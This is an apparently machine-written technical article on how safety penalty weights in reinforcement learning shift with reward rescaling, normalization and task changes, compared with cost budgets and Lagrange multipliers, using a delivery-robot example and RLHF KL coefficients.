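# Sensitivity of safety penalty weights to reward scale and task changes

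## Penalty weights, cost budgets and their units

A safety penalty weight sets how much reward one unit of harm cancels during the training of a reinforcement learning agent. Designers like these weights because they are easy to add. Software that maximizes reward can maximize reward minus weighted harm instead. But the weight is an exchange rate between reward and harm, so a value that produces safe behaviour in one setting can fail after someone changes the size of the rewards, the way the software processes them, or the task. The usual alternative is a cost budget, an explicit limit on expected harm. The training algorithm then searches for a weight that meets the limit.

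Reinforcement learning improves a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The return of a policy, written J, is its expected total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Many algorithms discount rewards, giving later ones less weight.

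Harm can be measured separately from reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei built a set of simulated robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes through clutter. On each step, the simulator reports a reward for progress on the task and a separate cost, which by default is 1 if the robot has done something unsafe, such as touching a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy over an episode is written C. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines total cost by the same formula as total reward, with costs in place of rewards, and describes algorithms that learn a separate estimate of each.

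### Two ways to encode safety

With both signals in hand, a designer can fold them into one objective and train the agent to maximize

J − λC,

where the penalty weight λ is a fixed number that the designer picks before training. Or the designer can keep them apart and train the agent to

maximize J subject to C ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. The second problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and a policy whose expected cost stays within the budget is feasible. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit.

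OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) illustrates the difference between a penalty and a budget with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Under a penalty, the designer sets the fine once, and reckless driving may still be profitable if the pay per trip is high enough. Under a budget, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the fine goes up until the car meets it.

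That adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier. The standard way to solve a CMDP is to maximize J − λ(C − d) over policies while the algorithm raises λ when the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. For any given λ, the term λd is a constant, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and the agent faces the same objective as under a penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) note in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the Lagrangian method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. The difference is that the designer chooses λ when using a fixed penalty, but chooses the budget d in a CMDP and lets the algorithm adjust λ.

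A budget on C limits the average cost. A robot with an expected cost of one collision per delivery may collide once on every trip or ten times on every tenth trip, and both patterns count the same against the budget. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, including limits on the probability of a high total cost and on the average over the worst episodes. They use the plain expected-cost version in their experiments, and "budget" refers to that version here.

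### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes. Route A is slow but has no traffic, Route B crosses a busy yard, and Route C cuts through a crowded market. Faster deliveries earn more reward.

| Route | Return J | Expected collisions C | J − λC at λ = 0.2 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| B | 9 | 1 | 8.8 | **8** | 5 |
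| C | 10 | 3 | **9.4** | 7 | −2 |

Route B scores 9 − λ. It beats A, which always scores 6, when λ is below 3, and it beats C, which scores 10 − 3λ, when λ is above 0.5. So B wins for every weight between 0.5 and 3. At lower weights the robot takes C, the market route, and has three collisions. At higher weights it moves slowly along A. A designer who wants B has a sixfold range of weights to choose from, but can't know the limits of that range until someone has measured all three routes.

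A budget of one collision per delivery also selects B. Only routes A and B meet the budget, and B has the higher return. To set this budget, the designer needs to know only how many collisions are acceptable.

### What λ and d measure

Since J − λC subtracts λC from J, λC must be in units of reward. The weight λ is therefore an amount of reward per unit of cost, which in the example is points per collision. The budget d is compared directly with C, so it is in units of cost alone, here collisions per delivery.

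The units of d are those of the cost signal. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits a vehicle's average power, so its multiplier is measured in task reward per unit of power. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, sets separate budgets for graph edges, interaction steps and tokens of text. It therefore has three multipliers in different units, such as accuracy gained per additional token, and comparing their sizes would be meaningless.

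Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties partly because a coefficient means nothing by itself. It only weighs one function against others that may have different units, so there is no obvious value to start from. A constraint level, by contrast, has the same units as the quantity it limits. They also argue that constraints make designers more accountable, because raising a budget from one collision to two visibly relaxes the safety requirement, while lowering λ also relaxes it but can pass for routine tuning.

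How badly people judge exchange rates of this kind can be seen in work on autonomous driving. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took reward functions from published papers and computed the return of three drives: a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. From these they worked out the crash rate at which each reward function rates driving and staying parked as equally good. Nine papers gave enough detail for the calculation. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. None of the nine demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, and the strictest would have approved a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that estimate. (One of the nine belonged to a racing game, where the comparison with real roads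 is unfair.)

Knox and colleagues discuss a defence of such low penalties. An agent that drives badly at first and faces a realistic collision penalty may correctly learn that it should not move at all, and then never improve. On this view, the published weights are meant to help the agent learn, not to measure how bad a collision is. Knox and colleagues propose instead keeping the realistic weight as the true objective and approaching it gradually during training. Either way, a weight chosen because training worked with it is not evidence of how much harm anyone finds acceptable.

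Knox and colleagues suggest removing the mismatch of units by expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. They point to the figure that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020 for the value of a statistical life, $11.6 million. Converting harm into dollars still requires an exchange rate, but that rate can at least be checked against an outside literature.

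A budget is not the right choice for every quantity. Ramirez and colleagues reserve it for requirements that are not negotiable, and accept that a penalty suits soft preferences or quantities with no clear threshold. Under a budget of 1, a policy with 1.01 expected collisions is inadmissible however much reward it earns, and an excess of 0.01 may be too small to justify rejecting it. Ray and colleagues defend a strict threshold for safety in particular, arguing that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, past which further reductions in cost no longer make the system usefully safer.

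### The return–cost frontier

The relation between weights and budgets is easiest to see in a plot with expected collisions on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. Routes A, B and C are at (0, 6), (1, 9) and (3, 10). The robot can also randomize between routes. If it takes B on half its deliveries and C on the other half, it averages 2 collisions and a return of 9.5, which is the point midway between B and C. Randomizing between neighbouring routes in all proportions gives the straight segments from A to B and from B to C. Together, these segments form the return–cost frontier, the highest return achievable at each level of cost.

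The slope of the frontier is the return gained per extra unit of permitted cost. It is 3 points per collision from A to B and half a point per collision from B to C. The robot's preferred route switched at weights equal to these two slopes because all points with the same value of J − λC lie on a straight line of slope λ, and the penalized objective is maximized where the highest such line touches the frontier. A line of slope 1 is flatter than the first segment and steeper than the second, so it touches at the corner, B.

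The slope and λ have the same units, and at the solution of the constrained problem they are equal. Economists call the multiplier at the solution, λ*, a shadow price. It is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the constraint loosens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of minimizing x² subject to x ≥ 1, where the solution is x = 1 and the multiplier is 2. Loosening the constraint to x ≥ 0.9 lowers the minimum from 1 to 0.81, an improvement of 0.19 for a change of 0.1, or close to 2 per unit. For the robot with a budget of 2 collisions, λ* is 0.5. With a budget of exactly 1, the frontier has a corner with a slope of 3 on one side and 0.5 on the other, and any value between them is a valid λ*.

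This example shows why a budget can't simply be converted into a weight. A range of weights corresponds to the budget of 1, and all budgets strictly between 1 and 3 correspond to the same weight, 0.5. At that weight B, C and every mixture of them score 8.5, so a robot trained with it may settle on C and exceed a budget of 2. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) constructed a monitoring task with the same difficulty. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. A policy that picks between its two available moves with equal probability solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can guarantee that an agent learns a policy that meets the requirements.

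In general, how far weights and budgets agree depends on the shape of the frontier. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the best return over all randomized policies is a concave function of the constraint level. For a cost budget, this means that each further unit of budget raises the best return by no more than the one before. Their proof generalizes the robot's coin flip. For any two policies, there is a third whose long-run frequencies of states and actions are a weighted average of theirs, so its return and cost are the same weighted average of their returns and costs. Weights and budgets therefore trace out the same frontier, and the result holds approximately for neural networks flexible enough to approximate any policy.

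Without randomization, the agreement can fail. Suppose the robot had to always take the same route, and B earned only 7. B would then beat A only for λ below 1 and beat C only for λ above 1.5, so no weight would select B, though a budget of 1 still would. Ramirez and colleagues prove the analogous result for a one-variable problem, where every penalty coefficient puts the solution at one of two extremes, never at the constrained optimum between them.

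Frontiers from real training runs are less regular. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated them for eight simulated tasks by training agents at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per weight. In a task where the agent circles inside a bounded area, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and hardly at all beyond it. In a button-pressing task, the slope is nearly constant. For a hopping robot with a speed limit, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Exact solutions could not produce that last upturn, because a fixed weight can only select points on the concave outline of what is achievable. The upturn more likely reflects imperfect training and averaging; Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing across very variable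 runs caused another irregularity in the same task.

### Rescaling, normalizing and changing the task

Three different changes can make a penalty weight unsuitable, and they may look alike in a training log because each can alter the size of the returns. They also occur together. In experiments by Spoor and colleagues, the navigation tasks yield returns in the tens and the speed-limited tasks yield returns in the thousands, so moving a weight from one group to the other changes both the task and the reward scale.

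Rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant ρ. If the robot's programmer counts rewards in hundredths of a point, ρ is 100 and the three returns become 600, 900 and 1,000. The streets, the collisions and the order of the routes by return stay the same, and only the unit in which λ is measured changes.

Normalization also rescales rewards, but the factor comes from the data. A common version divides each reward by a standard deviation that the software re-estimates throughout training, so the factor changes with the agent's behaviour, often without the designer seeing it. The effective weight is the weight that training then applies to raw cost relative to raw reward, and it may differ from the λ in the configuration file.

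A change of task alters what the robot can achieve without changing the reward formula or the software. For example, the yard on route B might fill with pedestrians, or the market might close. Points and collisions are still counted the same way, but the routes now sit at different places on the plot.

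## What happens to a penalty weight when the reward is rescaled

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant ρ multiplies the return of every policy by ρ, because a return is an expected sum of rewards, discounted or not. The expected cost stays the same. If the designer keeps the old weight λ, the agent now maximizes

ρJ − λC = ρ[J − (λ/ρ)C].

Multiplying every policy's score by the same positive constant doesn't change their ranking, so the factor ρ in front of the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best. The weight inside the bracket can change the best policy. That weight is now λ/ρ, so making rewards ten times as large makes the penalty a tenth as strong relative to the reward.

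To restore the old behaviour, the designer has to multiply λ by ρ. The objective is then ρJ − ρλC, or ρ(J − λC), which is the original objective times a constant. Similarly, a fine of 2 has to become 200 when prices are converted from dollars to cents.

Multiplying the whole objective by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy harder for an algorithm to find. It also multiplies the gradient by 100, and the gradient determines how far each training update moves the policy. In the simplest algorithms, this has the same effect as a learning rate 100 times as high, which can make training unstable.

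### The delivery robot at three reward scales

At λ = 1 and the original reward scale, the delivery robot takes route B and has one collision per delivery. The table shows its scores when the programmer multiplies the rewards by 0.1 or 10 and leaves λ at 1.

| Route | Expected collisions | Score, rewards × 0.1 | Score, original rewards | Score, rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **0.6** | 6 | 60 |
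| B | 1 | −0.1 | **8** | 89 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 7 | **97** |

On the same streets, the robot drives through the market and has three collisions per delivery when the rewards are larger, but takes the slow, empty route when they are smaller.

Not every rescaling has this effect. Route B wins whenever the weight inside the bracket, λ/ρ, lies between 0.5 and 3. At λ = 1, B therefore wins for any ρ between one third and 2. The largest such ρ is six times the smallest, and this ratio is the same for any λ at which B wins at the original scale. A designer who knew the interval could set λ to about 1.22, the geometric mean of its endpoints, and B would still win if rewards grew or shrank by a factor of up to 2.4. That margin covers small adjustments, but not a switch from metres to centimetres.

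The factor of 6 is the ratio of the two slopes that meet at B on the return–cost frontier. The sharper the corner, the more the reward can be rescaled without changing the best policy. The frontiers that Spoor and colleagues estimated suggest that real tasks differ widely in how much rescaling they allow. The frontier of their circling task has a sharp bend, so a wide range of weights should lead to policies near it. The frontier of their button-pressing task is almost straight, so a modest rescaling could move the agent from one end to the other. A smoothly curved frontier has no corners, so every rescaling changes the best policy at least slightly.

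### Rescaling the cost

Rescaling the cost has the opposite effect. If the designer multiplies every cost by κ, the penalty term becomes λκC, and the designer must divide λ by κ to compensate. Suppose the robot's software starts logging each collision as 5 instead of 1. A weight of 1 then acts like a weight of 5, and the robot returns to route A.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, found this dependence in a small grid world with four holes. Their agent's only goal is to spread its time as evenly as possible over states and actions, measured by entropy, while staying out of the holes. In the first version, a hole cost 50 and every other square −0.001, and they tested penalty parameters from 0.0005 to 0.01. When they cut the cost of a hole to 2, a factor of 25, they needed larger parameters for similar results and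 tested values about 25 times as large, from 0.013 to 0.25. They conclude that the right order of magnitude depends mostly on the scale of the safety constraint, although in their convergence theory it depends on the accuracy the designer wants.

The match is inexact. Wolf and colleagues penalize the square of the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit, rather than the amount itself, so shrinking that excess 25-fold shrinks its square 625-fold. They also left the cost of −0.001 for ordinary grid squares unchanged. Since the expected cost must not exceed zero, the first version lets the agent be in a hole for about one step in 50,000, and the second for about one in 2,000. The experiment supports the direction of the correction but can't confirm the factor.

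The same paper gives evidence that results can be quite insensitive to the penalty parameter. In the original grid world, values from 0.005 to 100 produced nearly the same final entropy once the agent met the constraint. The main drawback of a high value was slower training, which took about 2,200 epochs to converge at the low end of the range and 10,000 at the high end. On a cart-pole balancing task, parameters from 10 to 200 gave average entropies between 787 and 826, a small difference compared with standard deviations of more than 200.

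The shape of the penalty explains this tolerance. In J − λC, every collision lowers the score, so a high weight makes the robot prefer A to B. The penalty that Wolf and colleagues use is zero for any policy within the limit. If the robot were trained with that penalty and a limit of one collision, no weight would make A better than B.

Reward scale still affects how far the robot exceeds the limit. Suppose the robot mixes routes B and C so that it averages x collisions more than the one allowed. Its return is 9 + 0.5x, and a squared penalty with parameter β subtracts βx². The best x is 1/(4β), which is 0.25 at β = 1 and 0.0025 at β = 100. If rewards grow by a factor of ρ, the best x becomes ρ/(4β), up to the maximum of 2. At β = 1 and ρ = 10, the robot again takes the market route every time. This kind of penalty therefore removes one of the two ways to fail, but it requires the designer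 to specify a limit, as a budget does.

### Adding a constant to every step

A programmer might also shift the reward by a fixed amount at every time step, subtracting a point to encourage speed or adding one to keep all rewards positive. This changes nothing if every episode lasts the same number of steps, because every policy's total shifts equally, but if some policies finish sooner than others, their totals shift by different amounts.

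Suppose route A takes 12 steps, B takes 8 and C takes 4. Subtracting 1 point per step changes the returns from 6, 9 and 10 to −6, 1 and 6. At λ = 1 the scores are −6, 0 and 3, so the robot chooses C. The weights that select B used to run from 0.5 to 3, and now run from 2.5 to 7. The rule for rescaling doesn't work here because no single multiplier converts the old range into the new one.

Adding 1 point per step causes a bigger problem. The returns become 18, 17 and 14, and A, the slowest route, now has the highest return as well as the fewest collisions, so no penalty weight can select B. A budget of one collision would not select B either, because A is also within the budget and now earns more.

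The effect is more dangerous when harm ends the episode, because an agent that loses points on every step gains by stopping early. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four states. The agent loses 1 point per step, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state that also ends the episode is one step away. If the agent loses no more for entering the unsafe state than for an ordinary step, the best policy is to enter it immediately. The penalty has to exceed 2 points before the goal becomes the better choice. A programmer who raised the loss per step to 10 points would raise that threshold to 20, perhaps without thinking of the change as related to safety.

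### Rewards with no natural unit

The robot's designer can at least look up how many points a delivery earns. Developers of language models often train on a reward whose unit means much less. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. The usual fit assumes that people prefer the first answer over the second with probability

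1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. A gap of 1 point predicts that people will choose the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 points predicts 95%. The size of the gaps therefore reflects how consistently people chose, which is not the same as how much better the winning answer was. A model fitted to more consistent annotators would spread the same answers further apart.

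Standard tests of reward models can miss a change in reward scale. Accuracy, the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 rank three answers the same way as scores of 1, 2 and 3. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that multiplying all scores by a positive constant c leaves accuracy unchanged but multiplies the variance of the scores by c².

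The spread matters once training starts, because developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for drift. They keep a copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model π_ref, and train the new policy π to maximize

expected r − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The KL coefficient β is a penalty weight like the earlier ones, except that it penalizes drift from the reference model instead of collisions.

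The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. For a given prompt, the objective is the average under π of r − β log(π/π_ref). Moving r inside the logarithm turns this into the average of −β log[π / (π_ref e^(r/β))]. Apart from a constant, that is −β times the KL divergence between π and a policy proportional to π_ref e^(r/β). A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies match. The optimum is therefore

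π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β).

The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the penalty weight β only through the ratio r/β. Multiplying the reward by ρ changes exp(r/β) to exp(ρr/β), as dividing β by ρ would. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies.

If the reference model gives two answers equally often, their scores are one point apart, and β is 1, then the tuned model gives the better answer 73% of the time. If the scores are ten times as far apart, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time, and if they are a tenth as far apart, 52%. The delivery robot's choice stayed the same over a range of rescalings, but here every change in ρ changes the probabilities.

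Adding a constant to all scores for the same prompt is harmless because the resulting factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one. This is useful because human comparisons can't determine that constant. The cancellation depends on the model receiving one score for a complete answer. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, note that it fails when training treats each reasoning step as a separate decision, because a shift that varies with the context carries over into the value of later steps.

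Developers can change the reward scale without meaning to. Lamparth and colleagues study methods that edit a reward model to remove a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and observe that the edit also changes the overall size of the scores. A new policy may then differ from the old one partly because β has a stronger or weaker effect. They also trained a small Llama model with a direct length penalty of 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens, which made its answers shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Those penalties are measured in one reward model's points. If another reward model's scores were spread ten times as widely, the same penalties would discourage length a tenth as much.

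Many developers divide the scores by their standard deviation to make reward models comparable. This gives β a more stable meaning, but the effective weight in the original points becomes β times that standard deviation. This weight also changes during training if the software keeps re-estimating the standard deviation.

There is no settled way to choose β. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a sweep in which the smallest value, 0.002, did best. Ratings by a reference judge peaked at 1,122 with that value and below 400 with β = 0.1. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the middle of three values, 0.03, did best, and smaller values could make progress less stable. The two best values differ by a factor of 15, though the training methods and tests also differ.

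Reward-model scale can't fully explain such differences. The coefficient still needed tuning in the first sweep, which used an online form of Direct Preference Optimization. This method learns only from which of two answers the judge preferred, so multiplying the judge's scores by 10 would change neither the preferences nor the training.

Sometimes nobody can know the reward scale in advance. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a small language model by reinforcement learning, then reuse what it learned to improve a larger one. Their reward for an answer is the logarithm of the small model's probability of giving that answer after training divided by its probability before training. By the formula above, this equals the small model's original reward divided by its KL coefficient, plus a constant that depends only on the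 prompt. Nobody can recover the reward scale or the coefficient from the saved versions of the small model before and after training. Feng and colleagues conclude that no single KL coefficient for the larger model can suit every pairing of small and larger models.

Another approach is to adjust the coefficient during training. If the average reward signal in a batch is positive, the coefficient rises by 1%, and if it is negative, the coefficient falls by 1%, within the range 0.5 to 2.5. In the reported tests, this method raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 48.3% to 58.3%. However, it only partly solves the problem of unknown reward scale. Multiplying the signal by 10 doesn't change the sign of its average, so the rule can respond to scale only through changes in the larger model's behaviour, and the permitted range spans only a factor of 5.

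Another option is for the designer to set the amount of drift and let the coefficient adjust, much as a cost budget sets a number of collisions instead of a penalty for each one. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the same β led to different amounts of drift in models of different sizes, which made the models hard to compare. The experiments therefore used a feedback controller that adjusted β to hold the KL divergence at 0.15. The main findings also held with a fixed β.

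### A penalty large enough for any scale

A designer can set the penalty weight so high that no plausible rescaling of the reward changes the agent's choice. With a weight of 1,000, the delivery robot keeps choosing route A until the rewards have grown more than 300-fold. The choice is insensitive to scale because the robot no longer trades reward against harm, so a weight this large suits only a designer who wants no collisions.

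When the requirement is zero harm, a proof supports the reply. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers a deterministic system with failure states that it must never enter. Other states are doomed, meaning that they lead to failure whatever the controller does, like the state of a robot that has already driven off a ledge. The remaining states are safe, because the controller can avoid failure forever from them. If the time from entering a doomed state to failing has an upper limit T, there is a finite penalty p* above which every optimal controller avoids failure and earns as much as any safe controller can.

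The threshold comes from comparing the best case of leaving the safe states with the worst case of staying in them. In discrete time, it is

p* = [G + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V] / γ^T.

G is an upper bound on the reward that the agent can collect on the way to failure. r_out is the largest reward for a step that leads outside the safe states, and r_in is the smallest reward for a step that stays inside them. V is the lowest return that the best safe controller gets from any safe starting state. γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Dividing by γ^T compensates for this discounting, because the penalty may arrive T steps after the mistake.

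Every term in the square bracket is an amount of reward, so multiplying the rewards by ρ also multiplies p* by ρ. Each reward scale therefore has a sufficient penalty, but no single value is sufficient at every scale. The discount factor γ can have an even larger effect. With a delay of T = 10 steps, dividing by γ^T multiplies the bracket by about 1.1 when γ is 0.99 and by about 165 when γ is 0.6.

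A designer also cannot guess the threshold from the size of the rewards. The same paper describes a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ at 0.6. It was tested with three versions of the reward, and in each the satellite gained or lost at most 2 points per step. When it earned 1 point for sitting at its target and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned the point for being near the target at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because the satellite could collect reward while already on its way to failure. When it instead lost a point for moving fast and a little more for using its thruster, the penalty had to reach 136.

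The proof does not hold when some harm is tolerated. Massiani and colleagues show why with an agent that can stay safe for a reward of 0 or fail for a reward of 1, and is allowed a small risk of failure. The best permitted policy fails with probability 0.1. The agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of failure scores the same, so the agent has no reason to choose 0.1. The workable weights, which ranged from 0.5 to 3 for route B, are reduced here to a single value that still doesn't guarantee the right result. Doubling the reward would move that value to 20, and an agent with the old penalty of 10 would always fail.

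If the required penalty follows the reward scale, software could compute it from the task, which is the idea behind ROSARL. For tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive a penalty by multiplying the gap between the largest and smallest rewards by the longest expected time to finish, then dividing by a measure of how much the agent's actions affect whether it ends safely. This penalty makes an optimal agent as unlikely as possible to end in an unsafe state. Because it is a worst-case figure, a smaller penalty can be enough for a particular reward function, as in the first version of the satellite task.

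The longest time and the degree of control are hard to measure, so the algorithm instead tracks the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted for any state. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm penalizes it by the difference between these two values. If an accident lowers the predictions, the next penalty is larger.

This solves the rescaling problem in simple cases. One of the experiments used Q-learning, which stores a running estimate of the return for every action in every state. All the estimates started at zero, so multiplying the rewards by 10 would multiply every estimate by 10, and therefore the penalty too, and the agent would take exactly the same actions. With neural networks the match is only approximate, because their initial predictions and step sizes don't grow with the rewards.

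The penalty also performed well in a harder simulation, where a robot had to reach goals among hazards and the first collision ended the episode. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often than two methods with a cost budget of zero, though its return was lower. But ROSARL, like a very large fixed weight, aims for the least possible harm. It applies only where harm ends the episode, and it treats all unsafe states as equally bad. The delivery robot continues after a collision, and its designer accepts one per trip, so the method cannot select B.

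Large penalties also cause practical problems. In the gridworld experiments with ROSARL, agents with larger penalties took longer to learn, while those with small ones ended up in the lava. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and to badly conditioned problems, in which a single estimate has to be accurate for quantities of very different sizes. With a penalty of 111 and a task reward of 1, a 1% error in predicting the penalty is larger than the reward. They expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough, so the designer still has to find a threshold that changes with the reward scale.

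Some popular algorithms also give the agent a bonus for acting randomly, whose size depends on a coefficient called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with such a bonus no finite penalty makes the agent completely safe, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. A large enough penalty can make the probability of an unsafe action as small as the designer likes, and the agent's most likely actions are then safe. But a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to rise with the temperature. Multiplying the rewards by ρ without changing the penalty or the temperature has the same effect as dividing both by ρ, so the designer has to correct both.

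## Rewards divided by running statistics during training

Many training programs automatically rescale rewards to keep training stable. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that doubling the returns a neural network must predict quadruples the updates to its earlier layers. Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread keeps them in a consistent range, but it can make the safety penalty's effective weight drift.

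### How the software computes the divisor

Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated environments, has a reward normalizer that does three things at every step:

1. It multiplies a running total by a discount factor, 0.99 by default, and adds the new reward. When an episode ends, it drops the earlier rewards from the total.
2. It updates an estimate of the variance of that total.
3. It divides the new reward by the square root of the variance, after adding 10⁻⁸ to avoid dividing by zero.

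The divisor σ is therefore the standard deviation of a discounted running return, not of single rewards. In a code comment, a programmer calls this choice senseless and explains that it remains for backward compatibility. In the documentation's example, the rewards of a car taking random actions have a variance of 0.0009 without the normalizer and 0.010 with it. The normalizer makes the rewards about 3.4 times as large, so σ is typically about 0.3.

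Stable-Baselines3, a collection of training algorithms, divides rewards the same way and then clips the result to between −10 and 10 by default. Neither library subtracts the mean reward, which would shift the reward at every step and could change the best route. The normalizer in OmniSafe (2023), a library for safe reinforcement learning, does subtract the mean of individual rewards, then divides by their standard deviation and clips the result at ±5. It gives equal weight to every step since training began, so after a million steps, the next 100,000 make up only 9% of the data.

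### A penalty added after the division

Suppose the software divides only the reward and then subtracts the penalty. On each step the agent receives

r/σ − λc = (r − λσc)/σ.

While σ is constant, the effective weight is λσ. The table shows the delivery robot's results with λ = 1 in the configuration file throughout. The scores are J − λσC, in the original points.

| σ | Effective weight | Route A | Route B | Route C |
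|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | 8.9 | **9.7** |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | **8** | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | **6** | −1 | −20 |

As σ rises from 0.1 to 10, the preferred route moves from the crowded market to the empty road.

σ can change as the robot learns. Suppose a delivery earns 8 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and treat each delivery as a single step. With a success rate of p, the standard deviation is 8√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.8 when the robot succeeds 1% of the time, 4 at 50%, and 0.8 at 99%. If σ were computed from recent data, the effective weight would start in the range that selects B, rise into the range that selects A, and then fall back into the first range. If all past steps counted equally, σ would lag behind changes in the robot's behaviour.

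Rare rewards make early training especially unreliable. If an agent earns nothing for 10,000 steps and then receives its first reward of 1, an equally weighted estimate of σ is 0.01. A penalty with λ = 1 then has 1% of its nominal strength, just as the agent is learning what earns reward.

According to Gymnasium's documentation, the scaling will be wrong if the normalizer is new or the policy has changed recently. Stable-Baselines3 can save the running statistics, but a developer who reloads a policy and resumes training without them may continue with a different effective penalty weight.

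MASA, another library for safe reinforcement learning, has a wrapper that normalizes and clips the reward but leaves the cost in its original units. Any algorithm that subtracts a fixed multiple λ of that cost from the wrapped reward will have an effective penalty weight of λσ.

Dividing rewards by σ solves the rescaling problem. If a programmer multiplies all rewards by 100, σ also grows 100-fold and r/σ stays the same. With λ = 1, the penalty for a collision equals one standard deviation of return, whatever unit the programmer uses. But that standard deviation depends on the task and on the agent's current behavior, so the penalty's equivalent in raw reward varies with both.

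The change is also easy to miss. OmniSafe logs the original rewards and costs, which helps people interpret the results. But a designer can't work out the weight that training applied from those numbers and the λ in the configuration file unless the log also records σ.

### A penalty included before the division

If the software subtracts the penalty before normalizing, the agent receives (r − λc)/σ, where σ now measures the spread of reward and penalty combined. One unit of c still offsets λ units of r, because both terms are divided by σ. However, a large penalty raises σ, which shrinks the other rewards and penalties the agent receives.

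Suppose the robot's returns have a standard deviation of 1 before penalties, and one delivery in 100 ends in a collision with a penalty of 100, unrelated to the rest of the return. The penalty adds 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 to the variance, which rises from 1 to 100. The standard deviation is then 10, and dividing by it shrinks a 1-point difference between two routes to 0.1. Some optimizers compensate for small gradients, but a bonus for random actions keeps its size and becomes ten times as strong relative to the task reward. As collisions become rarer, the standard deviation falls again, but slowly if the estimate includes the whole training history.

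A simple correction is to estimate σ from the reward alone and divide both the reward and the penalty by it. This preserves λ, and collisions no longer inflate the divisor.

Clipping changes the size of the penalty relative to other rewards, even when the division doesn't. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and the robot collides on one delivery in 10,000. The standard deviation is again about 10, so the normalized penalty is about −100. Stable-Baselines3 would clip it to −10, which corresponds to 100 of the original points, a tenth of the penalty the designer chose.

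Raising λ to 10,000 still leaves the effective weight at a tenth of λ, because the standard deviation rises to about 100 and the clipped penalty corresponds to 1,000 points. For large penalties and collision rates p below 1%, a clip at 10 leaves an effective weight of about 10λ√p. The penalty therefore weakens as the robot becomes safer, falling to 1% of λ at one collision in a million deliveries. In tasks with many steps per episode, the discounted total carries each penalty into later steps, which raises the standard deviation further, so clipping begins only at lower collision rates.

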